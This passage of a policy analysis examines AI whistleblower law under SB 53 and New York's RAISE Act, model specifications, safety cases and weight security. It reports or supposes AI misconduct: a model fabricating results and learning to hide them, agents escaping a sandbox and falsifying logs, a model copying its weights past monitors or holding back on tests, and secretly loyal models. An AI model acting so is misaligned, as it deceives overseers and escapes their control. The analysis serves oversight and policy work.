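California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. Under it, an employer may not punish an employee for telling a government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate about something the employee has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. SB 53 gave AI companies new legal duties, so the law now covers more of what their employees might report. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the AI law think tank LawAI, explains that any employee can now report that a company hid a critical safety incident, misled the public about catastrophic risk or ignored its own framework.

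SB 53 gives further protection to *covered employees*, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may also report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. This part of the law binds all frontier developers, whatever their revenue.

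It is unclear how many employees SB 53 protects. Its whistleblower provisions define "critical safety incident" more broadly than its rules for reporting to Cal OES do, covering foundation models below the frontier threshold and theft of model weights that damages property without hurting anyone. LawAI points out that anyone working on information security is in some sense responsible for the risk of such theft, so a broad reading could protect a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might protect only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually settle the question, but until then employees have to guess whether they are covered before they speak up.

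A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, not proof. SB 53 protects warnings about a foreseeable risk, so San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* is wrong to list it as offering no protection before harm occurs. The newspaper appears to have confused the definition of an incident, which helps determine who is covered, with the dangers that covered employees may report.

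A more serious obstacle is that the danger must be large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. LawAI calls the threshold of more than 50 casualties unprecedented and worries that it will discourage people from reporting novel risks that are hard to measure. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on the draft of the California Report, cites laws without such a threshold that protect federal employees, railway workers and employees in Illinois who report serious public dangers.

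Covered employees may take their concerns to the Attorney General, including through the existing whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate. The list omits Cal OES, even though it receives the companies' own incident reports, so employees who go there are protected only if they report a breach of the law. LawAI says "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

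Early drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors, board members and corporate officers. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, removed these protections. The California Report had recommended covering contractors and third parties. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, regret that legislators also cut protection for outside evaluators at the last minute, since a company can use a non-disclosure agreement to silence them. METR's staff would therefore have had no protection under SB 53 if they had gone to the Attorney General about the internal models they assessed in 2026.

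Contractors have a slightly better chance of being protected than evaluators. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) warns companies that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold more than one employer responsible for the same worker. LawAI thinks a contractor who worked full-time for one developer for a long time might persuade a court that they are covered.

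Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies feared wider protection would expose their trade secrets and encourage unfair complaints. The fear about trade secrets seems weak, because a protected report goes to officials or stays inside the company, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request.

### Contracts, internal channels and remedies

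A frontier developer may not make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Including contracts matters because the Legislature's summary of the older law mentions only rules, regulations and policies. The company must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work and sending it to remote staff, or by sending everyone a written notice each year and getting an acknowledgement.

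Large frontier developers must let covered employees report anonymously through an internal channel. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report being shared.

LawAI expects that companies could often work out who made an anonymous report, especially if only a small group can use the channel, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them to try. An employee can use the channel on a good-faith belief, but can sue for retaliation under the new section only with *reasonable cause* for that belief. Someone who reported an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore be identified and have no protection under that section.

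If the company retaliates, SB 53 makes it easier than usual for the employee to win. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The employee can ask a court for an immediate order, such as one to stop a dismissal while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend it. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

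It is less clear how much money the employee would get. Greenberg Traurig lists damages among the remedies, and SB 53 preserves remedies available under other California laws, but the new section does not mention damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts further lawsuits over what relief employees can obtain.

The state's own penalty for retaliation is tiny. Retaliation is not one of the four violations that carry SB 53's million-dollar penalty, and LawAI puts the fine under the Labor Code at up to 10,000 dollars, or 0.002 per cent of the annual revenue of a company that only just qualifies as large. An employee's lawsuit is a much stronger deterrent, if the employee can afford to bring one.

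### New York relies on its older law

The final RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. None of the ten sections in the New York State Senate text forbids retaliation, limits what companies may put in employment contracts or requires an internal reporting channel. An employee can report a critical safety incident to the DFS office only as a member of the public. The act gives nobody a right to sue over violations. The office can demand more disclosure, but that power would be an awkward basis for creating employment rights.

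The RAISE Act does not affect other legal rights, so New York's general whistleblower law still applies. The San Francisco Public Press reports that this law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, it also covers contractors and does not require a mass-casualty risk, since a threat of significant harm to one person can be enough. On this point, it may protect New York employees better than SB 53 protects Californians. Fewer people benefit, however, because most of the leading American developers are based in California.

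### The letter that came out of OpenAI's exit terms

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign exit papers that barred him from disparaging it and from disclosing that restriction. If he refused, he could lose equity he had already earned, which OnLabor, a labour-law blog, values at about 1.7 million dollars. He refused, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that he was free to describe the secrecy clause because he had never signed it. The press reacted much more angrily than he had expected, and OpenAI changed its policy and let him keep the equity. William Saunders, another former employee, later told a Senate hearing that people who signed could not reveal that they had done so.

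On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven others published Right to Warn, an open letter to the companies building advanced AI. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, including all six who stayed anonymous, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them because it concerns illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles, none of which California has fully enacted.

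| What the signatories asked for | Covered employees under SB 53 | Other employees in California |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no threats to vested equity | No contracts that block protected reports; no right to criticise the company publicly and no mention of the employee's equity | Rules and policies may not block reports of lawbreaking |
| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Internal channel at large developers; Attorney General's hotline; no independent body | Hotline for lawbreaking; access to the internal channel is uncertain |
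| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, if trade secrets stay safe | No protection for going public | No protection for going public |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential risk information after other routes have failed | No protection | No protection |

SB 53 would block part of what OpenAI did in 2024. A company could not lawfully use an exit contract to stop a safety researcher from approaching the Attorney General, but it could still ask the researcher not to criticise it in public. The text does not mention former employees, so someone who had already left might have to argue that the section still applied. The clause that excludes a fall in the value of equity concerns the property damage that makes a risk catastrophic, so it does not settle whether a whistleblower could recover lost shares.

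The signatories asked for a right to go public only when no adequate anonymous process existed or when one had failed, and they wanted to keep confidential information out of public reports where possible. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about a dangerous internal model from a leak to the press, and neither state law would protect the leaker.

Kokotajlo asked for less in the interview a few months later. He agreed with Ball that protection should not extend to publishing a company's intellectual property. He cared most about legal permission to go to the government. He said it did not matter if companies could still fire whistleblowers, because many people would go if it was lawful but not otherwise. SB 53 gives covered employees that permission for catastrophic risks, along with some job protection. Other employees get that permission only when they have reason to think the company has broken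 the law.

In their 2024 TIME article, Kokotajlo and Ball called the whistleblower clause in the vetoed SB 1047 "reasonably close to the ideal". The San Francisco Public Press finds that clause much wider than SB 53's, since it covered contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees, and applied before any harm occurred. SB 53 also protects early warnings, but only those from covered employees. By Kokotajlo and Ball's standard, SB 53's main failing is that it protects too few people.

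### A dangerous result that breaks no law

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco works on making models better at running AI experiments. In March 2027 she notices that an unreleased model has been inventing results for experiments that failed. Her managers train it until they find no more invented results, then resume using it. She suspects it has only learned to hide them better. Nothing in the company's framework forbids what her managers did, and they have not misled anyone outside the company.

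The law protects her for warning the Attorney General only if she is a covered employee. The company would argue that her job is to improve models, not to manage the risk of incidents. She could reply that anyone who supervises a model with this much freedom helps to manage the risk of losing control of it. A judge might accept that, but perhaps only after she had lost her job. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the hidden failures could contribute to a catastrophe.

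If she is not covered, her protection depends on finding a broken law. The company would violate SB 53 if it had promised to investigate this sort of behaviour before using a model widely and then broke that promise. A vaguer promise would leave her with no violation to report. A weak framework therefore limits both what employees can safely disclose and what the Attorney General can enforce.

She could also tell a colleague on the safety team as part of her normal work. That colleague would probably be covered and could take the information to the Attorney General, because SB 53 does not require first-hand knowledge. This works only if the two teams are allowed to talk about the model, and Kokotajlo expects companies to restrict such conversations as they approach AGI.

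Small changes in her circumstances would make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|
| She works on the safety team and reasonably fears a catastrophe | Yes, under SB 53 |
| She has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its framework | Yes, like any other employee in California |
| She is a contractor | Uncertain; she would have to persuade a court that she counts as an employee |
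| She works for an outside evaluator | None under SB 53 |
| She works in New York and reasonably fears a substantial and specific danger to the public | Probably, under the state's general law |
| She goes to a newspaper | None under SB 53 |

Even a report from a fully protected employee might not change anything. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law. He could pass the report to other officials, but SB 53 does not require any of them to act on it.

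### Use of the protections in 2026

No employee appears to have publicly relied on SB 53's protections by late November 2026. This is weak evidence that nobody has used them, since employees' reports are confidential and a warning that worked might never become public. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports his office has reviewed. The yearly report may show how many people came forward, but the statute does not require it to show what happened to them.

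The protections could have mattered after the attack on Hugging Face, which Cal OES concluded OpenAI did not have to report. An OpenAI employee who believed in July that the agents' falsified logs made the attack a reportable incident could have told the state once the company missed its deadline. Protection would have depended on whether that belief was reasonable at the time, not on whether Cal OES later agreed.

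Employees may doubt that a report is worth the risk. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier company staff by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually worried. Still, an official who receives a report like the one in the example would need to understand how a model can learn to hide a fault. When Ganz and Koch wrote, the Attorney General's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert.

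### The stalled federal bill

A federal bill would protect more people than SB 53 does. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). They could report violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without having to predict 50 casualties. They could make the report to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. An employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back, double their lost pay, and other damages. Employers could not use a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had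 made a protected report.

The researcher in San Francisco would clearly be eligible for protection under this bill, but one phrase could still defeat her claim. According to Gitau and colleagues, the bill protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Her managers responded by retraining the model, and they could argue that this was appropriate. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase. They say it has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and would force employees to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate.

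They identify other gaps that matter at AI companies. The bill does not protect reports that a company has broken a state law, including SB 53, or protect outside evaluators who have no employment contract with the developer. It has no equivalent of California's immediate court orders. It does not expressly include equity in the double back pay, although equity makes up 44 to 57 per cent of engineers' pay at Anthropic, according to self-reported figures. It also does not protect the many foreign researchers whose right to stay depends on their employer.

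Gitau and colleagues would also let employees go public if official channels had failed, if using them would be futile, or if there was an imminent and serious danger. This is close to what the right-to-warn signatories wanted. Gitau and colleagues concede that no American law lets employees take such concerns straight to the public, though some other countries allow it when the risk is serious enough. They present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could keep innovating while the public learned quickly of a danger. However, an employee who misjudged the danger could permanently expose valuable secrets.

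The bill has support but has made little progress in Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed the latest action as the bill's referral to that committee on the day it was introduced. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, updated on 3 August 2026, listed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If Congress does not pass the whistleblower bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

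## Must developers publish what they train their models to do, and why they think them safe?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to publish a model specification, a system prompt or a safety case. Kokotajlo and Ball had asked for specifications, which state how a model should behave, and safety cases, which argue that the model will not cause a catastrophe.

### The closest duties in the two laws

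SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a transparency report to state a model's "intended uses" and any general restrictions on its use. A developer could meet the first requirement with a line such as "writing, coding and research". A specification would also set out whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict, what it should refuse to do, and when, if ever, it may mislead someone. The restrictions are rules for customers, so they reveal little about the model's own behaviour. An older California law requires developers to document the data they used to train a generative AI system, but not what they trained it to do.

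Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but this requirement leaves out much of what a specification covers, such as political bias, flattery and hidden advertising. The ban on misleading statements is similarly limited. A company could publish a false specification without breaking either law, as long as the false part did not concern catastrophic risk or the company's framework.

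A few sentences in a system prompt can change how a model treats every user. But a developer must publish a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, and it could reasonably decide that editing the prompt does not modify the model.

New York's DFS office might be able to require specifications under its rulemaking power, without a new act.

### Three reasons to publish a specification

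In TIME, Kokotajlo and Ball argued that a specification lets users tell intended from unintended behaviour. This matters in cases like that of Google's Gemini, which in 2024 drew Vikings, America's Founding Fathers and even Nazi soldiers as black or brown people because its system prompt called for racially diverse pictures. According to *Make The Prompt Public*, a 2025 blog post from the AI Futures Project, the same line of the prompt also told the model not to reveal the guidelines.

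That line let outsiders see that Google wanted varied pictures in general and had apparently not thought about historical ones. Otherwise, they could only have guessed whether Google had asked for the habit or Gemini had picked it up from its training data.

The second reason is that outsiders find mistakes sooner, much as publishing a program's code tends to make it more secure. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can run code to confirm a bug, while someone reading a specification can spot a contradiction, a gap or a bad priority but can't tell from the document how the trained model will behave.

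The third reason, people's democratic right to know what principles guide these systems, does not depend on AGI arriving soon. The AI Futures Project expects more and more people to get their information, and perhaps their opinions, from AI. In one of its examples, a sad user asks ChatGPT for reassurance and ChatGPT steers them towards a particular brand of antidepressant. The project did not think OpenAI would do anything so blatant, but it would have been more confident if it could check.

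### Why a public prompt is not enough

The post responded to an episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions with rants about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed a rogue employee and published Grok's system prompt. The AI Futures Project approved of publishing it, because the prompt is the easiest place to insert a bias quickly, and a public prompt would expose the bias.

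The evidence about Grok is weaker than the argument it is used to support. The supposed wording of the offending instruction comes from Grok's own output and may be fabricated. Some people also suggested that the instruction entered through a separate tool, in which case publishing the prompt would not have revealed it.

The AI Futures Project says developers usually give a model its values by writing a specification, which people and AI systems turn into thousands of questions with good and bad answers. Weeks or months of training on these teach the model to follow the specification. A patient company that wanted to influence public opinion subtly could build a bias into this training and publish an innocent prompt. The project therefore wants companies to publish both the prompt and the specification. It does not ask for the training material, which it thinks would be impractical for companies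 to release and for outsiders to read.

### Hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has trained it to serve a particular person or group without its other users knowing. The AI Futures Project runs war games about the arrival of superintelligence, and the outcome of some depends on a line in the specification. One version of the line might require the system to "always follow orders from your parent company's CEO", even when they conflict with its usual ethical rules. Another might require it to follow the company only through normal procedures and never to do anything illegal. If the specification is public, people can object to the first version before the system becomes powerful.

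The laws' definition of catastrophic risk fits this danger badly. In some of the war games, a chief executive's secretly loyal AI engineers a scandal that brings down a government. Such a scandal need not kill anyone, and it might cause far less than a billion dollars in property damage. The clause on crimes and cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, and the AI would be acting on a person's orders. A developer could plausibly leave this risk out of every document the two laws require.

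A company planning this could also publish a false specification. The AI Futures Project replies that companies are tempted to lie about many things, including car emissions and the calories in food, but mostly don't, because regulators, investors and customers punish lies more harshly than silence. If a chief executive published one specification and told staff to train the model on another, the project expects an employee would report the deception and the company would face at least a securities fraud charge.

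A good argument for making companies publish their specifications is that a company can currently hide a secret loyalty without lying, by publishing no specification. If it had to publish one, it would probably have to commit fraud to hide the loyalty, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime to the authorities. That protection helps only if someone who knows about the real specification is willing to report it.

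The project's answer is less convincing on a later danger, that a chief executive who already controlled a superintelligence might rewrite its specification before anyone could stop him. The project hopes that a well-aligned system would refuse because its earlier specification told it to behave ethically. But that assumes the earlier training worked, and Kokotajlo expects a hurried AI developer to fail at that.

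The project accepts some redactions. A specification might one day list the most dangerous bomb-making techniques so that the model knows what to avoid, and publishing the list would defeat its purpose. The company could black out the list, explain why, and have independent experts confirm that the hidden passage contained nothing else. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require developers to explain redactions in other documents, but not to have an outsider check the redacted text.

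### Who publishes what

According to TIME, by October 2024 Anthropic had published the constitution it uses to train its Claude models, and OpenAI had published its Model Spec, which describes in detail how ChatGPT should ideally behave. In 2025 the AI Futures Project knew of no other company that had released a specification. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared companies on their prompts.

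| Developer | Specification public by 2025? | System prompts public in November 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, for its own apps |
| OpenAI | Yes | No |
| xAI | None known to the AI Futures Project | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | None known to the AI Futures Project | No |
| Meta | None known to the AI Futures Project | No |

Anthropic has published the prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that this did not extend to the API, the service through which other companies build on Claude, and that the published versions left out descriptions of Claude's tools. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products, which conflicts with the Institute's account of xAI. Outsiders can use the published prompts to track changes. Willison turned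 Anthropic's archive into a version history and wrote detailed notes on what had changed between two Claude models.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their specifications voluntarily and could stop without breaking either law, while a large developer that stopped publishing its risk summaries would face a penalty. The AI Futures Project thinks a legal requirement in any large market could get companies to publish their specifications worldwide, which suggests that California could achieve this alone.

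### How a safety case differs from a summary of risk assessments

A summary of risk assessments describes the tests a company ran and their results, while a safety case has to explain why those results justify going ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties that argument to a given context, so a case for internal use would not automatically cover release.

Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new model to run experiments. Its risk summary might report that the model tried 200 times to copy its own weights out of the company's network and failed every time. A safety case could use the same (invented) result like this:

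| Part of the argument | Example | What a critic could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model will not copy itself out of the network while staff are using it | Could it get help from another model that has more access? |
| Evidence | It failed in all 200 attempts, and the monitoring system noticed each one | How much time did it have for each attempt? |
| Assumption | It was trying as hard as it could | Can it recognise a test and hold back? |
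| Assumption | Someone will respond to an alert before the copying finishes | Who is on duty at three in the morning? |

The summary need not mention the assumptions, so even an accurate one could leave the reader unable to ask the last two questions. Both laws require a company to describe how it reviews its precautions, but neither requires it to publish its reasoning about any particular model.

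In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped through an internal service that fetched software. The test was safe only if they could not exploit that service. A safety case would have had to state that assumption, and a reader could have asked what would stop the agents if it was false. A safety case might not have prevented the attack, because nobody at OpenAI knew about the flaw, and the company would probably have redacted the details of its network. OpenAI later concluded that it should not rely on a sandbox alone to contain a very capable model.

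### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

OpenAI proposed its own version on 28 September 2026, while it was pausing training of its most capable models after another agent had got around its internet restrictions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It called a safety case an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes a model harder to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

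IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would also keep records that agents cannot alter and track whether models notice they are being tested, with limits beyond which work must stop. Tracking this would help check the example's assumption that the model was trying its hardest.

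The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. They would apply earlier than the safety cases Kokotajlo and Ball wanted, but would not cover the internal use that worried them most. Neither news account mentions publishing the safety cases, and the people with a veto work for the company. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the plan would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully carried it out.

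OpenAI had introduced safety cases as an internal process by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. It admits that this slows its releases. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

In early December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that all companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they did not settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

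By promising safety cases in its SB 53 framework, OpenAI could give California some power to enforce them. The framework OpenAI published in May applies its risk assessments to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

### Why did legislators leave both out?

The findings at the start of each law do not mention specifications or safety cases, so they do not explain the omission. The synopsis of a California State Assembly committee analysis does not explain it either.

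The findings suggest one explanation. Legislators were making an existing industry practice, the safety framework, compulsory, and they may not have regarded specifications as an industry standard because these were much less common. They may also have thought that a law about catastrophic risk was the wrong place for a document that mostly concerns everyday behaviour, though both explanations are guesses.

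Safety cases would have been harder to write into law in 2025, since even OpenAI says it cannot yet make them rigorous. That is a good reason not to require a regulator to approve them, but Kokotajlo and Ball only wanted companies to publish them so that others could criticize them.

A law requiring developers to publish a specification would also have to require them to write one. Otherwise, a company could avoid the duty by never writing down what it trains its models to do. OpenAI and Anthropic already write and publish specifications, so the new burden would fall mainly on their competitors.

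## What must developers disclose about protecting model weights?

Both laws require a large frontier developer to describe in its published framework how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. This goes further than the proposals by Kokotajlo and Ball, which did not ask for such a description. But neither law requires a particular level of security or evidence that the precautions work, and a developer whose weights were stolen would usually not have to report the theft to either state.

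### Why a stolen model matters so much

A developer that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its basic design, which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), while training GPT-4 reportedly cost 78 million dollars and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly 200 million. Those figures describe models from 2023, but they show why someone would rather steal a model than train one.

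Once a model's weights leak, nobody can take them back. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time had leaked.

People with short timelines worry that a rival government could steal a model able to do AI research, while someone who expects AGI in several decades might regard weight theft mainly as the loss of a trade secret. If the rival is six months behind and time horizons double every four months, copying the model would immediately multiply the time horizon of the rival's best system by about 2.8. The developer would lose any lead it had hoped to use for safety work. A theft could also undermine an agreement to slow down, because the thief could secretly continue development from the stolen model. The AI 2040 plan would publish nearly all AI research but still keep the weights secure.

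Model weights are large files, which makes them harder to steal. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, assumes that a thief would have to move about 2 terabytes in a month. That is roughly 6 megabits per second, about the rate of one high-definition video stream, so a company can make theft much harder by strictly limiting the data that leaves its data centres.

Research secrets are harder to guard than weights. Dean says that stealing the most useful secrets would take about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, although his figures (1 kilobyte for the secrets and 2 terabytes for the weights) make it about two billion times less. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some secrets away. Both state laws mention only weights, so a company need not describe how it protects the methods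 a rival could use to build the next model.

### A scale for security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop. The budgets below come from Dean's summary of the scale.

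| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Attackers' budget and time |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to 1,000 dollars, several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to 10,000 dollars, several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Up to 1 million dollars, several months |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Up to 10 million dollars, about a year |
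| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to 1 billion dollars, several years |

Outsiders can only guess at the companies' security levels. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at about level 2 in December 2024, largely because he assumed around 1,000 employees at such companies could use the weights in their daily work. He thought Google might be at level 3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and said none of this was publicly stated.

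Dean thought that a company would probably need a lot of government help to reach level 5, and that even a top-priority effort would take about a year from level 3. The security professionals he polled at workshops mostly agreed that a company would need that help. They also largely expected a nation-state to steal a leading American model before 2030, though people who attend workshops on AI security may be more worried than others in the field.

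### What the framework must contain

SB 53 requires developers to describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from being changed or transferred by "internal or external parties", and the RAISE Act uses the same words. Including insiders is useful because RAND's experts generally agreed that they were a significant risk. Including changes to the weights matters too, since an employee who could secretly alter a model might give it a hidden loyalty.

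The word "unreleased" is less clear. It probably covers all weights that the company has not published, including those of a model it sells through an API. A company could argue that it covers only the weights of models not yet on sale, which would exclude most publicly known models. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, avoids the problem by using the word "nonpublic".

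New York requires more detail than California, and both states let companies redact information to protect their cybersecurity. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee observed that SB 53 did not "prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans, and the final version did not add a standard for protecting weights.

A description can therefore sound reassuring but mean little. These invented sentences could appear in a framework. The second column gives the lowest security level at which RAND lists the measures described.

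| What a framework might state | Where the measures first appear |
|---|---|
| We encrypt our weights, require multifactor authentication and log access | SL1 |
| Outside experts review our security, and we reward people who report flaws | SL2 |
| Staff can use the weights only through software designed to prevent copying | SL3 |
| Hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights | SL4 |

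The first sentence would probably reassure a reader without a security background, but according to RAND, level 1 reliably stops only the most trivial attackers. The later sentences are better signs, but they don't prove that a company has reached the level beside them. To reach a level, a company must also have all the measures of the levels below it, and one missing measure is enough for an attacker.

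California's law also has an exception for federal contracts. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary written soon after the signing, quotes a clause under which the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. If federal agencies helped a company reach level 5 under a contract that required secrecy, the company might be able to omit its description of weight security. The RAISE Act has no such clause.

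### What companies' own statements reveal

In 2024, RAND examined the voluntary safety policies that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to publish. The policies called for stronger security for stronger models, often defined by the kind of attacker the company meant to stop, but did not yet contain concrete plans for achieving it.

If a company says which attackers it plans to stop, readers can learn from later changes to that plan. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise to meet a standard aimed at state-level attackers, and readers could infer that it thought the standard too expensive or difficult to meet while its competitors were not meeting it. But a target does not show how secure the weights are now, whether the company has promised to reach it or only recommended it.

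OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra revealed that some of the company's internal work did not meet its new security requirements and had been paused. Two weeks later, OpenAI asked California to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It was mainly concerned about models escaping rather than being stolen, but some of the same defences protect against both. A thief inside OpenAI's network would need a route to the internet, much like the one the company's agents found before they attacked Hugging Face.

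Readers cannot use these statements to compare the two companies. Anthropic's is about an attacker it might one day have to stop, while OpenAI's is about a requirement that some of its projects did not yet meet. If both had given a level on the same scale, a customer, investor or legislator could at least have asked why one was lower.

### Thefts that no one has to report

Both laws require developers to report unauthorised access to weights only if it causes death or injury. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a large developer's best internal model in 2027 and the company discovers the theft. If nobody has been hurt, the company would not have to file an incident report in either state. It could also leave the theft out of its quarterly summaries, which cover only risks from internal use. The company could stay silent about the theft, though it could not lawfully claim that the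 weights were safe.

Now suppose that in October the thieves use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft would become reportable only if the company could tell that the attackers had used its model. That would be difficult, because the model would be running on the attackers' computers and leaving no records on the company's. If the company established the link on 10 October, its report would be due in New York by 13 October and in California by 25 October, more than four months after it discovered the theft.

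The laws may treat theft by the model itself more strictly than theft by a person. If the model deceived its developer's monitoring to copy its weights elsewhere, the item on deception could apply even without any injury, provided the escape demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state might also argue that losing weights worth more than a billion dollars was itself a catastrophe, since both laws count intangible property. That argument is doubtful because the company would still have its own copy, and it would not work if a person stole the weights, because the definition requires the model to do something harmful.

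The injury condition is a choice that other lawmakers have not made.

| Text | Weight incidents it covers |
|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Theft, unauthorised access, accidental release or escape, if it demonstrates an increased risk of critical harm |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Unauthorised access, alteration or copying, if it causes death or bodily injury |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal bill, June 2026) | Theft, unauthorised access and credible attempts at theft |
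| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, July 2026) | Any unauthorised access, alteration or copying |

The original New York wording appears in an earlier State Senate text and in a law firm's summary, Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Under that wording, the state could have argued that a hostile government's possession of the weights was enough to show the increased risk. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a commentary on that bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm.

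It is sensible to limit the duty, because "unauthorised access" could include an employee who opens the wrong folder, and a state emergency office has little use for a report about that. But a law can exclude trivial cases without requiring an injury. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), covers an attempted theft only if the developer reasonably judges that the attempt had a "credible prospect" of obtaining the weights.

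Many thefts would go unreported even under a rule with no injury condition, because companies cannot report thefts they have not noticed. Most of the advanced hacking groups RAND describes go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew about had never become public.

A security engineer who knew about the theft in the example could still warn the Attorney General. SB 53 would probably protect her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company's handling of the weights posed a catastrophic danger, because guarding them is part of her job.

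### Publishing a level instead of the defences

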